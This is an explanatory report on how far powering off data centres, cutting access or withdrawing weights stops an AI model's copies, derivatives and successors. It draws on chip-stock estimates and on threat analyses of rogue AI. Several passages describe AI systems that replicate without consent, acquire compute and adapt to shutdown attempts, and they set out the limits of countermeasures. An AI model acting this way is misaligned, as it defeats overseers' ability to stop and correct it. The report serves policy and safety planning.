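# Does Shutting Down an AI System's Main Compute Stop Its Copies and Successors?

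## What can be shut down, and what would count as success

Shutting down an AI system can mean cutting power to the computers that run it, closing it to its users, or withdrawing the file of numbers that makes up the model. Governments and AI developers discuss these steps mainly as emergency responses, for example when criminals are using a model for a large cyberattack or its operators have lost control of it. Shutdown looks practical because relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. But people can copy the model's file. How much a shutdown achieves therefore depends on whether there are already copies on other machines, altered versions, or newer models that can do the same work.

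### Weights, training and inference

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called weights, are the mathematical parameters the model uses to turn inputs into outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026), which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop.

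Training sets the model's weights. The developer's computers repeatedly run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A spam filter improves in much the same way, on a tiny scale, when people mark messages as junk.

Once training ends, the file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips and runs it. This is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Asking ChatGPT for a recipe, for example, starts one round of inference. Epoch AI divides inference into two stages. In the first, the chips process the whole question in parallel and store the intermediate results. In the second, they produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, reading through the weights again for each token.

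An instance is one running process of a model on some hardware. Two people who ask ChatGPT questions at the same moment may share an instance or use two on opposite sides of a continent. *Can we just pull the plug?* from If Anyone Builds It points out that neither person can stop an instance by switching off a phone, because the process runs in a company's data centre.

Only someone who has a model's weights can start an instance of it. The developer of a closed model and its hosting partners keep the weights, and everyone else uses the model as a service, as a student does when opening ChatGPT in a browser. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a hobbyist can run a small one on a laptop with no internet connection. A company may offer both kinds. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also released the open-weight gpt-oss series in August 2025.

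### Why training takes so many more chips than running

Barnett writes that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), while a single cluster of only a few can run it. Part of the gap comes from the amount of computation. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each weight in use. Training repeats that calculation across an enormous body of text and adds a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each weight should change. No single chip could finish this in a human lifetime, so developers divide the work among many.

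Dividing training among chips also requires communication between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes the usual method, in which several copies of the model train at once on different shares of the data and then synchronise their weights. Traditionally this has required very fast links between chips in one place. According to the paper, the largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, or about as much electricity as 80,000 households use. Newer methods reduce the traffic between copies, often by a factor of up to 500, and a few start-ups have trained models of around 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents. Those models are small by frontier standards and did worse on benchmarks than others of their size.

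Most of this does not apply to inference. A request involves only forward passes through the model, on one or a few pieces of data, so it needs less computing and fewer connections between machines, according to a study of power use in cloud data centres that Lockwood quotes in *Training vs inference*. Memory sets the minimum number of chips. In the racks that Epoch AI modelled, 72 Nvidia chips share 13.4 terabytes, or about 186 gigabytes each. At that size, three chips could hold Kimi K2.6, with a little room left for its users' conversations.

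Three chips can run the model, but serving it to the public takes far more. A full rack's theoretical throughput, before correcting for losses in real hardware, peaks at about 870 simultaneous users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. A service with hundreds of millions of users therefore needs many racks. OpenAI had access to computing power equal to roughly 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and over that year it split its computing about evenly between inference and the combination of research and training.

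### The three acts of shutdown

Cutting the power stops every process in the building, including training runs, running instances and other customers' work. The chips lose the contents of their working memory, but files on disk survive, so the operator can reload the weights once the power returns. The developer often cannot cut the power itself, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. For this reason, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers keep large training runs in specific data centres and set up a direct line to the cloud operator, who can then shut the hardware down at their request.

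Cutting access to a model leaves the machines on. The developer closes accounts, revokes the keys that other companies' software uses to reach the model, or blocks a country, as in the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Users lose the service at once, but the weights stay where they were and the chips are free for other work, which may include training the next model. Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill makes this distinction by proposing that a minister could order the shutdown of either data centres or the AI systems they use or deploy.

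Withdrawing the weights means deleting them from the developer's servers or, for an open-weight model, taking down the download page. This prevents anyone from starting a new instance from that file. It does not by itself stop an instance that is already running, because the chips hold their own copy of the weights in memory, and it does not affect copies that other people have downloaded. Released weights cannot be recalled, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even a closed model exists in more than one place, because ordinary training leaves many copies and saved checkpoints on different chips.

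### Copies, derivatives and successors

A copy is an identical set of weights on another machine. A derivative is an altered version of those weights, made for example by fine-tuning (brief further training on chosen examples) or by compression (storing each number in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware). A successor is a newly trained model that takes over an earlier model's role, as GPT-4 took over from GPT-3.

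The distinction between copies and derivatives matters because altering a model can change how it behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, warns that fine-tuning can bypass a model's built-in safeguards. Once users have downloaded the weights, they can modify, host and redistribute the model in ways the developer can neither see nor influence, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* says that after a release or a leak, the developer effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build on those weights.

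Developers can train a successor without such a file if they have chips, data and people who know how to train it. Some also use distillation, which means training the new model on an older model's outputs. A rival needs only access to the older model's service to collect those outputs, and can still use them after the service closes.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, make nearly the same division from a government's perspective. They distinguish the capacities to restrict training, inference and post-training, which is further work on a model whose main training is over. Restricting training affects successors, restricting inference affects copies, and restricting post-training affects derivatives, although a finished derivative also needs inference to do anything. They observe that if a dangerous model already exists,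 controls on training become much less relevant and inference becomes the problem.

The direct physical effects of each act differ by target:

| Act | Copies | Derivatives | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powering off the main data centres | Instances there stop; copies elsewhere run on | Those hosted there stop; others run on | Training there stops; training elsewhere continues |
| Cutting access | Users lose the service; copies in other hands run on | Versions the developer hosts for customers go offline; others run on | Training continues, without new outputs to distil |
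| Withdrawing the weights | No new downloads or restarts from that source | No new ones from that source; existing ones remain | Training continues |

### Three measures of success

The easiest standard to meet is a fall in total activity, measured in instances, tokens or users. Suppose that a share *s* of a model's activity takes place in the data centres that are shut down, and that a share *d* of the stopped activity, called the displacement, resumes on other hardware or with another model. The lasting fall is *s* × (1 − *d*). If 95% of the activity was in those data centres and 40% of it resumes elsewhere, the fall is 57%. If all the returning users went to another company's model, the activity of the original model's copies fell by the full 95%, and 57% is only the drop in AI use overall.

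By a much stricter measure, a shutdown succeeds only if no copy still runs anywhere. Suppose a model runs on 1,000 racks in its main data centres and on one rack that somebody else controls. Powering off the 1,000 cuts activity by 99.9%, which is a near-total success by the first measure but a failure by the stricter one. The remaining rack could still serve several hundred people at once.

Which of these matters more depends on the harm. Chatbot fraud relies on volume, so it shrinks as instances disappear, but a person who wants help with a pathogen needs only one instance. Even shutting down every running copy does not guarantee safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of, because other systems and people may already have acted on a model's outputs by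 the time it is shut down.

The remaining measure is delay, meaning how long activity takes to regain its old level, or how long until a successor can do what the stopped model did. A shutdown that looks futile after two years may still have delayed either by several months, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis want governments to be able to halt AI development partly to gain time to prepare. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds, and the leading closed model were withdrawn on its release day, no freely downloadable model would match it for roughly that long, though another company's closed model might match it sooner.

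### The dispute, and what evidence can settle

Kryś and colleagues think governments can intervene even with open-weight models, because running one at scale takes specialised hardware that is usually concentrated in central clusters and costs more than most actors can afford. Others expect copies and rivals to defeat a shutdown. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that a capable system could have code running elsewhere before its operators notice. When the British government refused a "kill switch" in September 2026, it told reporters that blocking models in Britain would not prevent their development or misuse abroad (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Barnett thinks training is much easier to restrain than inference, which implies that a shutdown would work better on successors than on copies.

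Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this question. Theory and threat analysis can show how a model might survive a shutdown and what each route requires, but not how likely survival is. Chip counts come close to measuring *s*, the share of activity within reach of the switch, but do not measure *d*. The best evidence on displacement is what users did when companies withdrew real models, but most of those users were ordinary customers looking for a substitute, and the developer was usually cooperating.

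Laboratory tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can show that a system is able to set up another working instance of itself. A failed test is weaker evidence because it applies only to the models available that month. Neither result shows how often copying would happen outside the laboratory. Real incidents provide more realistic evidence, but under less controlled conditions.

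Police actions against botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and file-sharing services provide a record of what came back after a shutdown and how fast, which does not yet exist for AI. The comparison is loose, because people rebuilt those systems and the software ran on almost any cheap machine, whereas a trillion-weight model needs hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. Training costs and hardware requirements help estimate how long a shutdown would delay a successor, because they indicate who else could build one and how soon. Past laws and inspections indicate whether a shutdown order would reach the right machines and whether anyone could confirm that it had worked.

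## What theory and threat analyses predict

The formula *s* × (1 − *d*) describes where activity settles after a shutdown, but it leaves out time. Users move to other machines over weeks or months, people keep copying the weights, and the authorities may keep searching for the copies. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much each of these processes matters. It also makes it easier to compare the published threat analyses, which are mostly qualitative and often concern different stages of a shutdown.

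### Growth, ceilings and removal

Suppose the model in the earlier example, whose activity fell by 57%, was running as 100,000 instances before a government cut the power to its main data centres. Of the 43,000 instances that remain, 5,000 never stopped and operators restarted the other 38,000 elsewhere.

Now suppose nothing returns on the first day, but the 5,000 survivors double every 30 days because people rent more machines and load the weights onto them. There are 10,000 instances after one month, 20,000 after two and 100,000 after about 130 days. The recovery time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, or 30 × log₂(100,000 ÷ 5,000). Every doubling takes the same time, so halving the number of survivors delays full recovery by only 30 days. Switching off 99% of the instances instead of 95% leaves a fifth as many survivors but delays full recovery by only 70 days.

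But the available hardware limits growth. If the machines outside the closed data centres can hold only 20,000 instances, growth stops at that number after 60 days, and activity stays 80% below its old level for as long as the main data centres are off. The limit also depends on the model. A derivative that stores each weight in half as many bits needs about half the memory for its weights, so the same machines could hold up to twice as many instances.

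The authorities can also keep removing instances after the first day, for example by seizing machines or asking cloud companies to close accounts. Suppose people start new instances at a rate of 5% a day while the authorities stop 8% a day. The total then shrinks by 3% a day, and the 5,000 survivors would fall to one after about 284 days (the natural logarithm of 5,000, divided by 0.03). If the authorities stop only 4% a day, the total grows by 1% a day, however many instances the original shutdown stopped. The 284-day estimate is optimistic because searchers tend to find the most visible instances first, so the removal rate would probably drop as the number fell. Anyone with the weights on a disk could also start new instances once the search was over.

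The shutdown therefore sets the level from which activity restarts and, while the data centres stay closed, the maximum it can reach. Whether activity rises or falls from there depends on continued removal, which is much less work after a shutdown because there are fewer instances to remove. To hold steady a population that would otherwise double every 30 days, the authorities must remove about 2.3% of it a day, or about 115 instances when there are 5,000 and 2,300 when there are 100,000.

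Successors follow a different curve. A half-trained model does little useful work, so a successor's activity stays near zero until its developer finishes training it, then jumps to the level the available chips can support. Closing the training data centres delays that jump. If the closure lasts six months and the developer has no other cluster, the successor arrives at least six months late.

### Taking out the hubs of a network

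A well-known result from network science seems to favour targeting the largest sites. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) built two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. In the second, called scale-free, most nodes had only a few links, while a small number of hubs had many. The researchers removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two remaining nodes.

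Randomly removing up to 5% of the scale-free network's nodes made no difference, because a random pick nearly always hits a node with few connections. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average path length between nodes, and removing the best-connected 18% or so broke the network into small pieces. The even network, which had no hubs, broke up after losing about 28% of its nodes, whether the researchers removed them at random or started with the best-connected.

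The internet of the time behaved like the scale-free model. Albert and colleagues tested a map of 6,209 networks and the links between them. Removing a random 2.5% of the networks did not lengthen the average path, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The map broke apart once about 3% of the networks had been removed, starting with the best connected.

Closing the largest data centres stops an AI system's activity at those sites, which may be most of it, but does not make the rest collapse. A rack that runs a language model needs electricity and a file of weights, and it can answer its users whether or not a larger data centre in another country still exists. A few large data centres dominate AI computing much as hubs dominate the internet, but the experiments measured whether nodes could still reach one another, so the results do not show that closing 3% or 5% of sites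 would bring an AI system down.

The experiments also left out regrowth. Removed nodes never returned, and the surviving nodes made no new links. Albert and Barabási acknowledge this kind of limit in their later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*. They write that robustness almost always has a dynamical component, but they deal only with the shape of the network. Their result carries over better to systems whose parts depend on each other. If thousands of AI agents coordinate through one server, or if most people download a model from one website, losing that hub disrupts more than the hub's own share of the activity.

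### How much can run on the machines that are left

In the invented example, the ceiling made the difference between a full recovery and a lasting fall of 80%. Kryś and colleagues believe the real ceiling is low because specialised chips are expensive and concentrated. For the same reason, they do not think releasing a model's weights is equivalent to spreading its capabilities on a large scale. The most advanced chips are expensive partly because of their very fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost.

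This argument is strongest for harms that need volume, such as chatbot fraud, where investigators could also look for a criminal group's large orders for computing power. But it depends on the specialised chips staying in large clusters and on the clusters' owners obeying the authorities.

Kryś and colleagues say that peer-to-peer networks could undermine their own case. In such a network, computers communicate directly, without a central server assigning the work. If one machine fails, the others reorganise and a replacement gets its instructions from its peers. The network might run or even train a model without a single operator whom a government could give an order. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, no training system was fully decentralised, but at least one start-up had made this its stated goal, and developers were also working on decentralised inference.

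Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Kryś and colleagues warn against translating that figure into AI capacity, because the calculations are very different. Protein simulations divide into jobs that each computer can do by itself. A trillion-weight language model does not fit on a home computer. It could run across several, each holding part of it, but slowly, because they would have to pass intermediate results to one another over ordinary internet connections for every token.

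These networks are better suited to producing derivatives of existing models than to training successors. Post-training often needs little communication between machines, and Kryś and colleagues expect it to work particularly well on scattered hardware. After a shutdown, volunteers who could not train a frontier model from scratch might still be able to improve a released one.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much less reassured by the cost of running a model at scale. He is concerned with models he calls catastrophically dangerous, including those that could cause a catastrophe directly or give substantial help in building a model that can. A harmless model also counts if somebody could modify it to do either. He argues that governments would have to find and monitor the small clusters that can run such models, as well as the large clusters used for training.

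He considers this prohibitively difficult and thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on a cluster that nobody monitors. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might still stop the spread, but they could hardly confirm that no other copies existed. After a public release, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model.

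Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and grades how hard each would be to reverse. He puts the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of one that can operate autonomously in the worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse. He grades hidden stocks of chips as difficult to reverse and the subversion of monitoring equipment as reversible. These grades are his own judgements, not measurements, but they explain why he would rather prevent a dangerous model than hunt for it afterwards.

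His analysis also connects copies with successors, which Kryś and colleagues mostly treat separately. A model that can do AI research could discover better training methods through inference alone. A government might close every large training centre but leave a few instances of such a model running in a basement, then find a year later that a successor needs far less computing power than anyone expected. Stopping training would then delay successors for less time than it first appeared.

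How serious this is depends on how much research a few chips can do. Many recent models give better answers when they compute for longer, and Barnett accepts that a model might become dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute this way. In that case, dangerous use might be feasible only on large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring. His position would then be close to that of Kryś and colleagues, because surviving copies could not do enough to cause a catastrophe.

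Barnett's preferred plan restricts training above a set amount of computing power and lets people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. If rival states did not trust each other's monitoring equipment, they could, as a last resort, power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors confirm it. That would halt successors on the inspected hardware, but it would also remove the useful services that made the plan politically acceptable.

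### Stopping a system that has already spread

Everything so far assumes that people decide where the model runs. In 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of the AI evaluation organisation METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, about AI systems that spread without their owners' consent. Citing METR's work, Barnett says future systems may obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts. He adds that some of these systems might spread widely without being close to capable of large-scale harm.

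Gruetzemacher (2026) says that very little published work deals with what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He proposes a framework with two parts: response, which covers containing the system and neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand so that an incident does less damage.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), by a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed analysis of the technical options. It starts from an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens the survival of the US government and human well-being on a large scale. Vermeer considers only measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He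 excludes cutting the power to data centres as too local, so his conclusions concern the options that remain when shutting down the main compute base is no longer enough.

One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and he suspects that large computing facilities may have good protection of this kind, but nobody can know the real effect without trying it.

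The pulse would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people. It could destroy the electricity and communications networks that a government would need to keep fighting, while the AI might restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, especially worldwide. If the authorities know which machines to target, he suggests they would do better to cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region.

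Shutting down the internet would work differently, because it would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do this:

- Stopping the routing of traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of which are outside the United States.
- Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more manageable, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the address records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
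- Physically disconnecting the internet would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and with over 600 active or planned undersea cables.

The research on hubs applies here because the purpose is to break connections. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Private links and satellites would carry some of the rest. In all three cases, the AI would keep running wherever it already was, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

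In the invented example, a successful internet shutdown would push the daily rate of new instances towards zero but would not stop any of the existing 5,000. If the shutdown also prevented investigators from sharing information and reaching machines remotely, the removal rate would fall too, and the population would stay roughly the same until the network came back.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI tools against the rogue system. "Digital vermin," an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power so the rogue AI couldn't use it. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue system and delete it, though one strong enough to win might itself be hard to control. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but stresses that they are highly speculative.

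Defenders using AI to find a rogue AI's surviving copies could run it in whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from many different devices. The defenders would lose this important advantage if they shut down every large data centre. They could keep it by shutting down only the rogue model's instances and leaving the machines available for other work, provided that the operators could still trust the machines.

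Vermeer discusses the rogue AI as a single system. Its copies, derivatives and successors would not all feel these measures in the same way, however. The following effects can be inferred from how each measure works:

| Measure | Copies | Derivatives | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Stop where it destroys hardware or power supplies; stored files may survive | Same as copies | Training stops where it destroys hardware or power supplies |
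| Internet shutdown | Run on, but spread more slowly | Run on; people can still make new ones locally | Training inside one data centre can continue; training across distant sites stalls |
| Digital vermin | Have less computing power | Have less computing power | Training slows only if the programs reach its clusters |
| Hunter/killer AI | Stop where it finds them | May escape a search for the original file | Training continues unless the tool targets it too |

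Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention is therefore especially important. His paper is an expert assessment without simulations or tests, and he calls it preliminary. His conclusion also depends partly on his decision to exclude local power cuts and disconnections. He notes that if governments and companies planned together before a crisis, they could act quickly in many places at once, which would make those measures an option again.

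### A simulated crisis

RAND has also examined how officials might handle such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of them were in the same group. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

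The scenario had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories for unknown reasons.

The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, so several suggested investing in ways to identify the source of an AI-enabled attack faster. They also looked for measures that would make sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

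All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have infected, but thought the US government was poorly equipped to do so. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, who could switch them off, or what harm the shutdown itself would cause. The government would also need the cooperation of the private companies, some of them abroad, that many of the machines came from. Most of this discussion concerned robots, vehicles and infrastructure rather than the data centres that run AI models, so it is more relevant to the government's general ability to organise a shutdown than to closing a main compute base.

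The participants considered ways to strike back at the agents, escalating from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for essential services and a channel to China that the two governments would set up before any crisis. In every run, some participants argued that the country would have to keep developing AI for its own cyberdefence during the attack, which again makes a complete shutdown less attractive.

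Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario described. Smith and colleagues wrote that spread into the scenario, so the exercise does not show that agents could really spread that far. It is better evidence about preparation. After a week of game time, people with relevant experience still lacked a list of what to switch off, a plan for doing it and a reliable way to coordinate with the owners.

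### Assumptions behind the disagreement

These analyses are not fully independent. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercise, Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, and Barnett cites both Vermeer and Kryś and colleagues. The analyses largely agree that a model is difficult to recall once it has spread, but their agreement on this or any other point is weaker evidence than agreement between separate findings would be.

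Where Barnett disagrees with Kryś and colleagues, much depends on how much harm a single instance can do, so both could be right about different models. A ceiling of 20,000 instances would be a large success against mass fraud, but one instance may be too many if the model can help design a weapon or invent better training methods. Barnett says his measures are less useful to governments that would accept considerably lower assurance, and therefore less safety.

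The analyses also assume different things about who keeps the copies running. A person who hosts an illegal model can be deterred by a fine or run out of money. An autonomous agent would not respond to a fine, but it would need the same chips and memory as a human operator and would have to buy or steal them. The ceiling might therefore be lower for agents acting alone than for people running the same weights openly. Barnett and Vermeer both consider agents that may overcome this obstacle, while Kryś and colleagues say only that AI agents make the problem worse.

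The analyses also differ in what they assume the authorities know and who will help them. Kryś and colleagues consider chips in large clusters with identifiable owners. Vermeer considers a system that has already spread across the world, and only those measures the United States could carry out alone. Barnett wants an international agreement, probably built around the United States and China, because a shutdown in one country would not stop development elsewhere. If investigators knew where the copies were and foreign governments were willing to act, Vermeer's case would be much more like an ordinary series of local shutdowns.

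Barnett, Vermeer, and Kryś and colleagues do not estimate how fast copies would multiply after a shutdown or how fast investigators would find them. These rates determine how long a government can safely wait. If copies doubled every 30 days, their number would grow by about 18% in the week between the two turns of RAND's exercise. If they doubled every day, it would grow 128-fold, unless the hardware ran out first.

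## Where the chips and the copies are

After a shutdown, AI activity can recover only as far as the chips that stay on allow. The speed of recovery depends partly on how many people already have the weights. Data on chips is better than data on copies of the weights, because chip companies report their sales to investors, while nobody has to report storing a copy of a model.

### The stock of AI chips

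AI chips differ widely in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 million of them were running if new chips take two quarters to go into service, or 16 million if they take one.

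Chip sales up to the middle of 2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so the total by then was probably around 31 million. That total is a rough calculation, not a published estimate.

Epoch AI works out these totals from the chip companies' revenue, average prices and analysts' estimates, and most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two. It counts dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), including chips that owners have since retired. It doesn't count gaming cards and laptops, although people run small models on them.

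Peak speed also understates how much inference depends on the newest chips. A second index from Epoch AI estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when AI agents work with long texts. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 50% of the world's peak computing power but about 73% of its capacity for this kind of inference, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT. A shutdown that mainly reached Blackwell chips would therefore remove more of this capacity than a count in H100-equivalents suggests. The index estimates theoretical capacity, however, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, one type of Blackwell chip achieved only about half the calculated throughput.

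### Owners and users

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter.

Estimating these shares mostly involves dividing up Nvidia's sales. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts estimate how much each of them buys. Epoch AI then compares the results with the companies' capital spending, according to its *Methodology*. This comparison led it to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue from about 11% to 13%. Epoch AI assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those two companies, and Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group. A significant minority of the world's chips is in an "Other" category that is not fully broken down.

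Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI separately estimated how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. The estimates range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, to 1.7 million for OpenAI, and total about 6.1 million. That is between 38% and 51% of the chips then running. The individual figures are uncertain; Google DeepMind's, for example, could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

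The remaining chips did other work, such as choosing posts for Instagram, generating images and running open-weight models. Copies of a stopped model could in principle move to them, but they would have to replace some of that work. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, and the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Spare chips are therefore scarce, which limits how many copies could move unless the people who want the model back can outbid other customers.

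Developers vary widely in how much of their computing power a few switches could cut off. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 90% of its total, at two sites in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic had about 500,000 at an Amazon campus in Indiana, around 40% of the 1.2 million it used. These shares change quickly. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of one Memphis site, so cutting the power there could now stop Anthropic's models instead of SpaceXAI's. Shares of hardware are also only a rough guide to *s*, the share of a model's activity, because some of the chips are used for training.

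Closed models also run on chips that their developers do not operate. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI thinks including Microsoft's inference might add around 25% to OpenAI's computing total, or 50% at most. If OpenAI uses half of its own computing for inference, an extra 25% would mean that Microsoft runs about a third of the inference on OpenAI's models. Powering off only the data centres that OpenAI rents would leave that third running.

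### Countries and sites

Epoch AI's latest estimates of each country's share of AI computing power use customs records to track chip shipments from Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the United States acquired 72% of the computing power added since 2022 and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) also puts the American share above 70% and rising. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on slower chips.

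Other figures for China's share differ. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* estimates that Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 6% of the world total. A study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues (2025), cited in Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), puts China's share at about 15% and the United States' at roughly three-quarters.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips and include hardware that a company keeps abroad. The dataset behind the Pilz study covers only 10 to 20% of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, so a few missing clusters could shift its percentages. The customs figures are newer and cover more of the market, so they are the better guide, at least for the United States.

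An American order would reach more computing power than any other government's. But if 28% of the estimated 31 million H100-equivalents are abroad, that is still about 8.7 million. American companies own some of these and might switch them off on request. Anyone wanting to run a model elsewhere would also have a choice of countries. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) found 30 countries where public cloud regions offered GPUs.

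To cut the power, the authorities also need to know where the data centres are. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had used satellite images and permits to trace an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power to 86 sites. Each site has about half a percent of the world total on average, but sizes vary widely. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Coverage is also uneven across countries. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that when the list had just over 60 sites in July, three were in China.

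Barnett may still be right that the vast majority of AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, because the 56% of the world's capacity missing from Epoch AI's list could include many large sites. For now, a government working from that list would reach less than half of the world's capacity.

### What a remainder of 1% could do

Barnett expects the number of AI chips in other places to grow even if a large share of all chips remains easy to track, and warns that enough untracked chips could support a large hidden training run. Even a small share of the world total is a large number of chips.

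If a shutdown reached 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would remain, enough to fill 25,000 servers with eight H100s each. If the total was 31 million by mid-2026, the remaining 1% would fill almost 39,000 servers. Fewer chips would remain if they were newer, since about 87,000 TPUv7s equal 200,000 H100-equivalents.

For comparison, OpenAI serves around a billion people, and half of its computing power at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. The leftover 200,000 would equal almost a quarter of that if their owners used them for nothing else. So 1% of the world's chips could in theory restore a substantial part of one popular model's activity, but not AI use as a whole.

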